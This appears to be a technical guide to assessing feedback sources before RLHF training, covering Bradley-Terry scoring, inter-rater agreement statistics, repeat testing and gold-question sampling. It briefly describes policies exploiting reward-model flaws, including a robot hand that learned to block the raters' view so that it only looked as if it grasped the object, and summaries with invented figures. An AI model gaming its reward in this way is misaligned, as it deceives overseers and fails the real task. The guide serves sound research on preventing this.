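# Checking how reliable a feedback source is before training an AI model on it

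## What a feedback source is and why it is checked before training

A feedback source is whoever or whatever supplies the judgements that developers use to train an AI model. It may be a paid rater, a panel of specialists, the users of a product, another AI model, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier judgements to score responses. Developers depend on these sources because the qualities they want from a language model, such as helpfulness or good sense about when to refuse a request, are hard to define exactly. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these judgements as a proxy signal for goals that nobody can write as a formula.

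Training a model on human feedback is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three linked processes: people give feedback on a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate that feedback, and the developer trains the original model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the feedback can pass through the reward model to the policy, so developers check a source before they train on it. They measure whether raters agree, mix in questions with known answers, compare the labels with those of experts, or test a reward model on a public benchmark such as RewardBench.

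### From one label to the policy

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article, and the developer samples two responses. Response A is accurate but a little flat. Response B reads better but contains a figure that isn't in the article. A rater sees the prompt with both responses and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's label form a preference pair. The response the rater picked is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

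A rater who looks up the figure will pick A, while one who skims may well pick B. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. Even careful raters can miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

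A developer can replace the rater with an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare responses. It receives instructions, the user's prompt and the two responses, much as a person would. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* reproduces influential instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which include ignoring the order and length of the responses. AI judges are known to be influenced by both, and instructing a judge to ignore them doesn't show that it does.

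One labeled pair carries little information, because most developers keep only which response the rater preferred and discard how strong the preference was. The reward model learns from a large collection of such pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. Accurate summaries tend to score high when careful raters produced the labels. If the raters skimmed, the reward model may learn that polish outweighs accuracy, and a policy trained to earn high scores will then write polished summaries with invented figures. The policy's training uses only the score, so the original labels can't be seen at that stage.

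### How comparisons become scores

The standard link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, scores of 5 and 4 imply the same preference as scores of −3 and −4. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

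Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to the source's labels. For each pair, the reward model computes the probability of the label the source gave, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model already scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 for a label that prefers A and 1.31 for a label that prefers B. The slope of the loss shows how strongly each label pushes on the gap between the scores, and its size is 0.27 for the A label and 0.73 for the B label. If A is in fact the better response, the wrong label therefore pushes almost three times as hard as the correct one.

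The model also assumes that a single number can represent a preference, which is doubtful. The RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists difficulties including that preferences drift, depend on framing, and can be circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all of those choices. Some of the disagreement that a check records may come from these difficulties rather than from carelessness.

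### Three uses of a reward model

Developers use a finished reward model in several ways, and a flaw in it does different damage in each. Suppose the model gives four responses to one prompt scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5.

**Best-of-N** is the simplest method. The developer samples N responses, here four, and keeps the one with the highest score. As Lambert notes in *Rejection Sampling*, this leaves the underlying model unchanged. The reward model only has to give a good response the highest score. Sampling more responses raises the chance of getting a good one, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that it also raises the chance of getting one that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

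**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the policy on preference pairs without using a separate reward model during training. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, shows that the policy then acts as its own reward model. The implied score of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving that response and the starting model's. Training widens the gap in implied score between the chosen and rejected responses. Both probabilities can fall during training, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. A reward model can still supply the labels. Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one by drawing a rank at random. With the four scores above, the pair might be the 2.0 response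 and one of the 0.5s. Any errors the reward model makes in labelling are then part of the dataset before training starts.

**Reinforcement learning** uses the reward model throughout training. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the policy's weights are updated to make high-scoring responses more probable. This repeats, often thousands of times. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of its starting point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm, limits how far the policy can move in a single round and adds a model that estimates how well a response is going at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits that model. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and rates each one relative to the rest of its group, as RLinf's software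 documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains. The four scores above average 1.0, so GRPO would make the 2.0 response more likely, leave the 1.0 response roughly where it was and make the other two less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing in response to the reward model's scores, so the reward model has to score responses that did not exist when it was checked. A developer using best-of-N can sample typical responses in advance and see how the reward model ranks them. There is no strong reason to expect a single check to be equally informative for both methods.

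### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a source gives the same judgement of the same thing. Validity is how closely its judgements match the quality that training is meant to increase. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but it does not by itself show validity.

Casper and colleagues describe a robotics experiment in which flawed feedback trained the wrong behavior. The researchers wanted a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object in three dimensions, but the human raters judged its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which the raters could not distinguish from reaching for the object. Other raters would presumably have approved the same attempts, since they would have seen the same images. A developer who measured only agreement between raters would have judged the source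 reliable, even though the resulting policy did not do the task.

According to Lambert, it is common to set an AI judge's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. This makes the judge's verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. For example, a judge that favours long answers will still favour them, and will do so more consistently.

Low reliability is more informative about a rater's accuracy than high reliability. Suppose a rater labels the same 100 pairs twice and reverses 40 of the labels. If each pair has one right answer, one of the two labels on each of those 40 pairs must be wrong, so at least 40 of the 200 labels, or 20%, are wrong. If the rater had reversed no labels, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

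### Random and systematic error

Random errors have no pattern, such as when a rater hits the wrong key or briefly loses concentration. Systematic errors go in the same direction whenever some feature is present, such as when raters prefer the better-written summary whether or not it is true. Any real feedback source has both kinds, and their proportions affect the trained model more than the total amount of error does.

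Adding raters reduces random error. If each of three raters is right on 80% of pairs and they err independently, their majority vote is right on about 90%, and with five such raters it is right on about 94%. But if all of them are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, the vote stays at 80% however many raters the developer hires.

Accidental and systematic errors also affect the reward model differently, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. Suppose A is better than B, and accidents flip 10% of the labels on pairs like this one. With enough data, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2 points. If accidents flip 30% of the labels, the gap shrinks to about 0.8. The reward model becomes less confident but still scores A higher, as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. Systematic error can reverse the order. If most raters pick B because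 it reads well, B gets the higher score, and more labels from the same raters make the reward model more confident in that ranking.

The usual mathematical description of RLHF makes this easy to overlook. In the version that Casper and colleagues set out, each piece of feedback depends on the human, the example and random noise. They warn that reality departs from this framework in several ways, including that mistakes can be correlated across raters. In their example, raters who must choose text that satisfies certain constraints drift together towards evasive answers with little content.

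### Where the checks sit

Each check examines the path at a particular point.

| Check | Point on the path | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The labels | Judgements of the same item by different raters, or by one rater at different times |
| Known-answer questions | The labels | A source's judgements with established answers |
| Comparison with experts | The labels | A source's judgements with those of a specialist panel |
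| Reward-model benchmark | The reward model | Its scores with the labels on a fixed set of test items |
| Test on the policy's own outputs | The reward model or AI judge, just before training | Its judgements with trusted labels on responses that the policy really produces |
| Small training trial | The policy | The model after a short run with the model before it |

The table lists the checks roughly in order of rising cost, and the later ones measure something closer to the effect on people. A label affects people only after passing through a reward model and a training run, and either step can weaken or magnify an error. Agreement is the only check in the table that needs no outside standard, so it can measure reliability but not validity. The others depend on an answer key, a panel or a set of test labels, and they can be no better than that standard. A standard also shapes the source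 when it is used to choose raters. OpenAI has described selecting raters for their agreement with its researchers' judgements, which Casper and colleagues see as a clear selection effect on the preference data.

All of these checks are substitutes for a full training run. Frick and colleagues hold that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it leads to a good language model after training, and that in principle nothing else matters. That test requires training a new model with the reward model and evaluating the result, which they call "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming". Because of the cost, even their own experiment, which used public votes on the platform Chatbot Arena, covered only nine reward models. A full run is also a poor way to diagnose problems. If the policy turns out badly, the final result alone doesn't show whether the fault lies with the labels, the reward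 model or the training settings.

A check is useful to the extent that its result predicts how the trained model will turn out, especially how well it will align with what people want from it. A good score and a bad score may support predictions of very different strength, as the rater with 40 reversals shows. Some benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of test items on which it scores the better response highest. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that a good score on such benchmarks is necessary for strong RLHF training but does not guarantee it.

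## Measuring how far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Developers usually measure agreement first. They have several raters label the same items, or one rater label the same items twice, and count how often the labels match. This is easy to do, but the result is easy to misread because a match rate of 80% can come from careful raters, from raters who pick the same option almost every time, or from raters who share a mistake.

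### Collecting the repeated labels

The developer starts with a random sample of the items that the source will later label, keeping the same mix of prompts and responses, because the mix strongly affects measured agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, the company's own researchers judged which of two summaries was better. They agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, in which both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which set a model's summary against one written by a person.

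Raters should also work alone. The same researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so agreement measured after discussion isn't comparable to agreement between independent labels. To measure self-consistency, the developer mixes some earlier items back into the work after a gap, with the two responses in reverse order. A rater who always picks the left-hand response will then be marked as inconsistent.

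The number of shared items determines the precision. If raters agree on a proportion p of n items, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 73% agreement, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 items, 4 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. A hundred items are enough to identify raters who are close to guessing. A developer comparing two vendors whose raters agree 70% and 75% of the time needs more than 1,000 items from each to tell them apart reliably.

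The simplest way to get an interval for the chance-corrected statistics described below is the bootstrap. The developer draws items at random from the sample, each with all its labels, and puts each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. The developer then computes the statistic on the new sample, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If only a few raters took part, the developer should draw raters at random as well, because otherwise the interval describes only those few people and not the pool that will do the work.

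### Choosing a statistic

Raw agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of comparisons. It is easy to explain, but two raters who label preference pairs at random will agree about half the time. The other common statistics subtract an estimate of this chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who choose between unordered options. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

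κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To find p_e, the developer multiplies the two raters' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Quadratic-weighted kappa suits ordered scales, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, where a near miss should count for less than a wide one. Its formula is

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

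Here O_ij is the share of items that one rater scored i and the other scored j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the squared distance (i − j)², so a one-point difference counts 1 and a four-point difference counts 16. Weighted and unweighted values are not interchangeable. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), which tested a search system for engineering drawings, two raters who graded relevance as 0, 1 or 2 had a kappa of 0.36 unweighted and 0.52 weighted.

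Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, who can differ from item to item as long as every item has the same number of ratings. For each item, the developer calculates the share of rater pairs that agree, which is 1 if three raters are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one. The average of these shares replaces p_o in Cohen's formula. To get p_e, the developer squares each label's share of all ratings and adds up the results.

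Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of the group. It compares the average disagreement within items, D_o, with the disagreement between labels paired at random from the whole dataset, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha works with missing labels, any number of raters, and both ordered and unordered scales. It therefore suits crowd work. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five assessments per response. The alpha between each worker and the average of the others was 0.320, with an interval of 0.296 to 0.344.

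Teams can reasonably choose different agreement statistics for similar data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used weighted Cohen's kappa for NVIDIA's dataset of scored responses. Few of the roughly 1,000 raters shared a set of items, so the team judged Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable. However, alpha tolerates missing labels, so it would also have been an option.

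The developer should compute the chosen statistic separately for each question the raters answer. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) pooled all the grading dimensions and obtained a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, which was higher than the average of the separate values. Pooling has this effect because raters can agree that answers generally score higher on one dimension than on another while disagreeing about which answers are good. The separate values can also differ widely. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two responses were, alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for meaning.

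### Eighty matches out of a hundred

Suppose two raters each choose A or B on 100 preference pairs and agree on 80 of them. The table shows two ways this can happen.

| | Both chose A | Both chose B | They differed | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater chose A 50 times | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Each rater chose A 85 times | 75 | 5 | 20 | 74.5% | 0.22 |

If raters agree on 80% of items and labels are split 50/50, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. With an 85/15 split, chance agreement rises to 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.745)/0.255, or about 0.22.

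Statisticians disagree about whether the low value is a flaw in kappa or a fair warning. The argument for a fair warning is that each rater chose B on 15 pairs, and the other rater agreed on only five of them. If B means "this response is unsafe", the raters showed little shared ability to find unsafe responses, which the 80% agreement rate hides.

The objection to kappa is that it can fall even when the raters are no less accurate. Two independent raters who are each right 89% of the time would produce the upper row if A is the better response in half of the pairs, and the lower row if A is better in 95% of them. Kappa drops from 0.60 to 0.22 because its chance term is calculated as if the raters often chose A out of habit, when in this case A is usually correct. Gwet's AC1, a rival statistic, uses a chance term that shrinks as labels become lopsided, and it gives 0.60 for the upper row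 and 0.73 for the lower.

Two of the rater pairs in *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* had almost the same raw agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa because nearly every answer to some of its safety questions was "no", which makes chance agreement high. *Play Favorites* (2025) does the same for its human raters, all three of whom agreed on 81% of items. If a developer also publishes how often each label occurred, readers can work out any of these statistics themselves. In preference data, randomising which response appears as A keeps the labels close to even and largely avoids the problem, but safety labels can't be balanced this way.

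Many papers describe kappa values in words. The best-known scale, proposed by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch in 1977, calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, the agreement between the raters in the table is either moderate or fair depending only on how often A was the better response. The uncertainty from sampling can also span several bands. With 100 items, the usual large-sample formula gives a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.76 for the upper row and −0.03 to 0.46 for the lower. The bands aren't based on evidence about how models turn out after training on labels of that quality, so they are weak guides to whether a source is good enough.

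### What agreement implies about correctness

A developer ultimately wants to know how often the labels are right. Suppose each pair has one correct answer and two raters each find it with probability a, independently of each other. Both are right with probability a², and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². With only two options, raters who are both wrong have made the same choice, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

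Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies an accuracy of about 84%. An accuracy of 16% would produce the same agreement, so the developer must also assume the raters do better than chance.

The formula assumes independent errors, and differences in difficulty between pairs are enough to make it inaccurate. Suppose two raters are always right on 46% of the pairs and each toss a coin on the other 54%. They agree on the 46% and on half of the rest, or 73% in total. Their accuracy is also 73%, well below the 84% that the formula gives, although neither rater is biased.

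Inferring accuracy from agreement is even less reliable when raters share errors. Suppose 20% of the pairs contain a polished but false response that fools both raters every time. The raters then need to agree on only about 66% of the remaining pairs to reach 73% overall. If their errors on those pairs are independent, each rater is right on 79% of them, or 63% of the whole set. If more pairs fooled both raters and overall agreement stayed at 73%, accuracy would be lower still.

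Unless we assume independence, agreement only sets limits on accuracy, as it did for the rater who reversed 40 labels out of 100. At 73% agreement, the two raters' average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%.

OpenAI's summarisation data allow a rough test of whether raters' errors are independent. Taking the majority label of three raters increased agreement with the company's researchers from 72% to 77%. If all errors were independent and everyone were equally accurate, agreement would have risen to about 78%. If the raters were guessing at random on the hard pairs, it would not have risen. Much of the error in that dataset apparently behaved like independent noise, although the comparison can't detect mistakes that the raters and researchers shared.

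Direct evidence that agreement tracks accuracy is modest. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) compared crowd workers, trained annotators and ChatGPT on several labelling tasks and found a correlation of 0.36 between agreement and accuracy. Squaring this suggests that differences in agreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The paper measured accuracy against the trained annotators' own labels.

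### Agreement in preference datasets

Early agreement rates from the large developers lie between 60% and 80%. In OpenAI's summarisation study, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, close to the 73 ± 4% rate among the researchers themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports 72.6 ± 1.5% agreement among the raters who produced its training data. A separate group, hired without OpenAI's usual screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Screening evidently does not guarantee higher agreement, and the second group's higher figure does not show that its raters were better.

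Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between crowd workers and the company's researchers. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, which measure agreement among raters. Anthropic had recorded only one label per item. When *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected new labels, they matched the originals 59% of the time and had an alpha of 0.25. If there are two options and each is chosen equally often, that alpha corresponds to a raw agreement of about 62%.

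Agreement is high in some newer datasets partly because researchers discarded the labels that fitted worst before measuring it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of more than 40,000 preference pairs, has a weighted kappa of 0.890 after this filtering. For an earlier dataset from the same company, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", and the weighted kappa of the raw labels was 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping the pairs where even those three were far apart, increased it to 0.843. Removing the pairs whose average was a tie raised it to 0.878.

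This kind of filtering would increase agreement even among raters who were guessing. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will get the same answer, so keeping the three most similar labels always gives perfect agreement. The raw 0.489 is better evidence about the raters than the 0.878, which describes a dataset from which the team had removed most of the disagreement. This matters because a developer who hires the same raters will get unfiltered labels.

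People can reach high agreement when the task allows it. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's preference data for the human values it contains, such as information seeking, duty or justice. Five researchers discussed the categories over several rounds, practised on examples and then independently coded the same 200 items, reaching an alpha of 0.85. If those items had the same mix of values as the full audit, raw agreement was about 89%. The researchers used a written codebook to name the value in a text, which is a different task from deciding which of two responses is better. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of what training and clear definitions can achieve than of how closely preference raters should be expected to agree.

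### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels behind two datasets to find out why raters disagree. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and its weighted kappa is 0.268. For HelpSteer2, they included pairs that the published dataset leaves out and inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the scores the rater gave the two responses. This produced a weighted kappa of 0.389, lower than the 0.489 above, for which NVIDIA asked raters to compare the responses directly.

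The team counted a pair of responses as diverging when raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often several for one pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
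|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal compared with another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering compared with refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

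Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than rater error. The table better supports a weaker claim, that most contested pairs differ in style or have an unclear prompt. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the text, and when three of them coded the same pairs independently, their kappa was just under 0.6. Raters might split over length because one likes brief answers, or because a tired rater didn't finish the long one. A single round of labels can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show whether each rater would make the same choice again.

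### Asking the same rater twice

In a repeat test, a rater scores the same items again, and the two sets of scores are compared as if they came from two raters. Agreement tends to be higher than between different people because any stable taste or bias affects both sets. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, although alphas between the same raters were as low as 0.329.

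*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses mathematically how a company could monitor paid raters, and compares repeating items with checking labels against an expert's. When opinion on a pair is close to evenly split, a careful rater will often differ from the expert for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch is weak evidence of low effort. Assuming the same rater would still be consistent with their own earlier choice, repeated items give a more precise estimate of the rater's quality than expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes.

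If the gap between the two rounds is long, the rater's judgment may change in the meantime. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the rounds was 0.54. Most changes were of a single point. The researchers attribute them to the rater having become more sensitive to errors in how the images portrayed people, which would make the later scores better than the earlier ones. Very small tests show almost nothing about a rater's consistency. If a rater repeats all of five choices, the standard exact confidence interval for their true consistency still extends down to 48%.

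The way AI judges work almost guarantees that they do well on repeat tests. In a 2023 study, ChatGPT's labels matched between runs 91% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. Agreement was 79% among trained annotators and 56% among crowd workers. These figures can't be used to rank the sources, because ChatGPT was compared with itself while the people were compared with each other.

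Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many training labels don't express a preference at all. They used two public datasets with 100-point scales. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers used a language model's numerical representation of each prompt to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the scores as a conflict. The median rater had conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

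Those rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. The search in PRISM matched prompts but not responses, and only 65 of the 136 conflicts the researchers examined involved identical responses. In the rest, the rater may have liked one response more. The total is also unclear. The main analysis gives 136 conflicts among 683 pairs, or 20%, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 among 43,933, or 55%. In PluriHarms, the comparison rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected the two prompts in four of those pairs to receive different scores. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, the gap exceeded 15 points in 29% of cases and 30 points in 17%.

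In 44 cases, a PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to the same response from the same model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that the rater constructed on the spot. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how common such conflicts are. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine a plausible preference behind the scores.

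### Noise to remove or differences to keep

Developers who regard disagreement as noise take a majority vote, discard contested pairs and drop raters who often differ from the rest. The case for this is that some disagreement is plainly error. Between a seventh and a quarter of the diverging pairs in the table above involved a factual or similar fault in a response, which some raters presumably missed. HelpSteer2-Preference removed contested pairs because their true preference could not be estimated confidently and they were expected to disrupt training.

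If disagreement reflects what different people want, the same procedure removes information. When three people in five prefer the longer answer, for example, a majority label records only that it is better. A developer who filters by agreement is therefore choosing whose taste the policy will learn. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. They propose keeping every label and training a reward model to predict a spread of scores instead of a single one.

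Ghafouri and colleagues object to both approaches because each assumes that a preference exists to be averaged or preserved. They also found that, in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency as the spread of a rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, adjusted for how that person used the scale. Some of that spread may be a sensible response to prompts that differ in harm. They leave open whether filtering on this measure would improve a reward model.

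In many cases, a developer can find out why raters disagree by sending contested pairs back to the same raters. Suppose ten people split five to five on a pair. If all ten repeat their choices a few weeks later, the split reflects a stable difference between them. If only about five do, the group was probably guessing, and neither a majority vote nor a more complex reward model will recover a preference from their labels.

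Raters whose disagreement is stable may want different things, or they may have understood the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean supportive. Repeat tests can't distinguish these explanations, because raters will be consistent in both cases. Asking narrower questions sometimes can. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement was higher when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, at 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which suggests that part of the original disagreement was over how to weigh one against the other.

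## Testing a source with questions whose answers are known

Raters can agree with each other and all be wrong, so the next check compares their labels with answers the developer already trusts. The developer mixes known-answer questions, also called gold questions, into the ordinary work and counts how many the source gets right. The test works for a paid rater, an AI judge or a reward model. The score is more informative when there are more questions, when they closely resemble the real work, and when the answer key is right.

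### Finding and hiding the questions

Some tasks have answers that anyone can verify, such as a maths problem with one solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests. For open-ended writing, the developer can plant an error. Changing one figure in an accurate summary makes it worse, so the original and the altered version form a preference pair with a known label. The developer also controls the difficulty, since a wrong total in the first sentence is easier to catch than a misattributed quote in the fifth. The developer can also ask several experts to label pairs independently and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. In robotics, a simulator records the robot's exact speed, which the developer can compare with a rater's judgement.

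A good test question is one that almost every careful rater would answer the same way and that looks like the rest of the work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive both criteria from a mathematical model of paid raters. They used a reward model to help pick such questions from preference data and tried them on workers recruited through Prolific. The questions were better at revealing how the workers behaved than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey items that tell the respondent which option to choose. However, raters who share the reward model's biases will find questions chosen this way easier to pass.

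To hide the test questions from raters, the developer should match the length, topics and formatting of ordinary items, randomise which side the better response is on, and avoid fixed positions in the queue. A pilot group can check whether the questions are well hidden by trying to pick them out. If their guesses are much better than chance, paid raters will learn to spot the questions too.

One gold question in every 20 items is a reasonable starting rate. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week then answers 50 gold questions, which uses 5% of the labelling budget. A higher rate in the first few hundred items identifies unsuitable raters before they have labelled much. The developer also needs a steady supply of new questions, because 50 a week will use up a pool of 500 in ten weeks.

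### How many questions are enough

A source that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works well when accuracy is high. The simpler formula that works for agreement rates gives 82% to 98% here, and it gives an interval of zero width for a perfect score.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. If a source gets 45 of 50 questions right, the lower limit is the accuracy at which it would get 45 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get 45 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. This gives an interval of 78% to 97%. For 50 out of 50, the interval is 93% to 100%. Adding questions narrows the interval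 slowly. With 200 questions and a score of 90%, Wilson's interval still runs from 85% to 93%.

Often the developer only needs to decide whether to keep a rater. For this, Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, a method manufacturers use to accept or reject batches of goods. The developer chooses an acceptable accuracy and an unacceptable one, then limits the risk of rejecting a good rater (the producer's risk) and the risk of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk).

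Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy is acceptable and one with 70% is not. Requiring at least 8 correct answers out of 10 rejects only 7% of the 90% raters, but it passes 38% of the 70% raters. To find a better rule, the developer sets limits on the producer's risk (the chance of rejecting a good rater) and the consumer's risk (the chance of passing a bad one). The developer starts by allowing no errors and finds the smallest number of questions that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. If that many questions would put the producer's risk over its limit, the developer allows one more error and searches again. With limits of 5% on the producer's risk and 10% on the consumer's, this gives a test of 33 questions with up to six errors allowed.

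Testing in stages reduces the average number of questions per rater. In double sampling, the developer might ask each rater 20 questions, pass those with two errors or fewer, fail those with more than seven, and ask the rest another 20. Raters who get the second set pass if they make no more than seven errors across all 40 questions.

A fully sequential test updates the decision after every answer. The version below uses the probability ratio test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Each correct answer adds 1 point to the rater's score and each error subtracts 4.4, because an error is much stronger evidence against the rater being 90% accurate than a correct answer is for it. The rater passes if the score reaches 9 and fails if it falls to −11.5.

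| Rule | 70% raters accepted | 90% raters rejected | Average questions for a 90% rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 correct | 38% | 7% | 10 |
| 27 of 33 correct | 9% | 4% | 33 |
| Two stages of 20 | 7% | 4% | 26 |
| Running score | about 10% or less | about 5% or less | just under 20 |

The share of accepted raters who are bad differs from the consumer's risk because it also depends on who applied. If one applicant in five is a 70% rater and the rest are 90% raters, the bad raters make up 9% of those accepted under the ten-question rule and 2% under the 33-question rule.

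These calculations assume independent answers drawn from a large pool of questions, so ten variants of one planted error provide less evidence than ten different questions. Klie and colleagues mainly consider a different case, where an expert inspects part of a finished batch of labels. That part can be a large share of the batch, so they replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which accounts for sampling without replacement. They found that acceptance sampling could give similar statistical guarantees with up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate.

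### Acting on a failed test

The pattern of errors often suggests the cause. Errors scattered across many kinds of question point to carelessness or fatigue, while errors on one kind may mean that the rater misread an instruction. If most raters miss the same question, the developer should check the answer key before blaming the raters.

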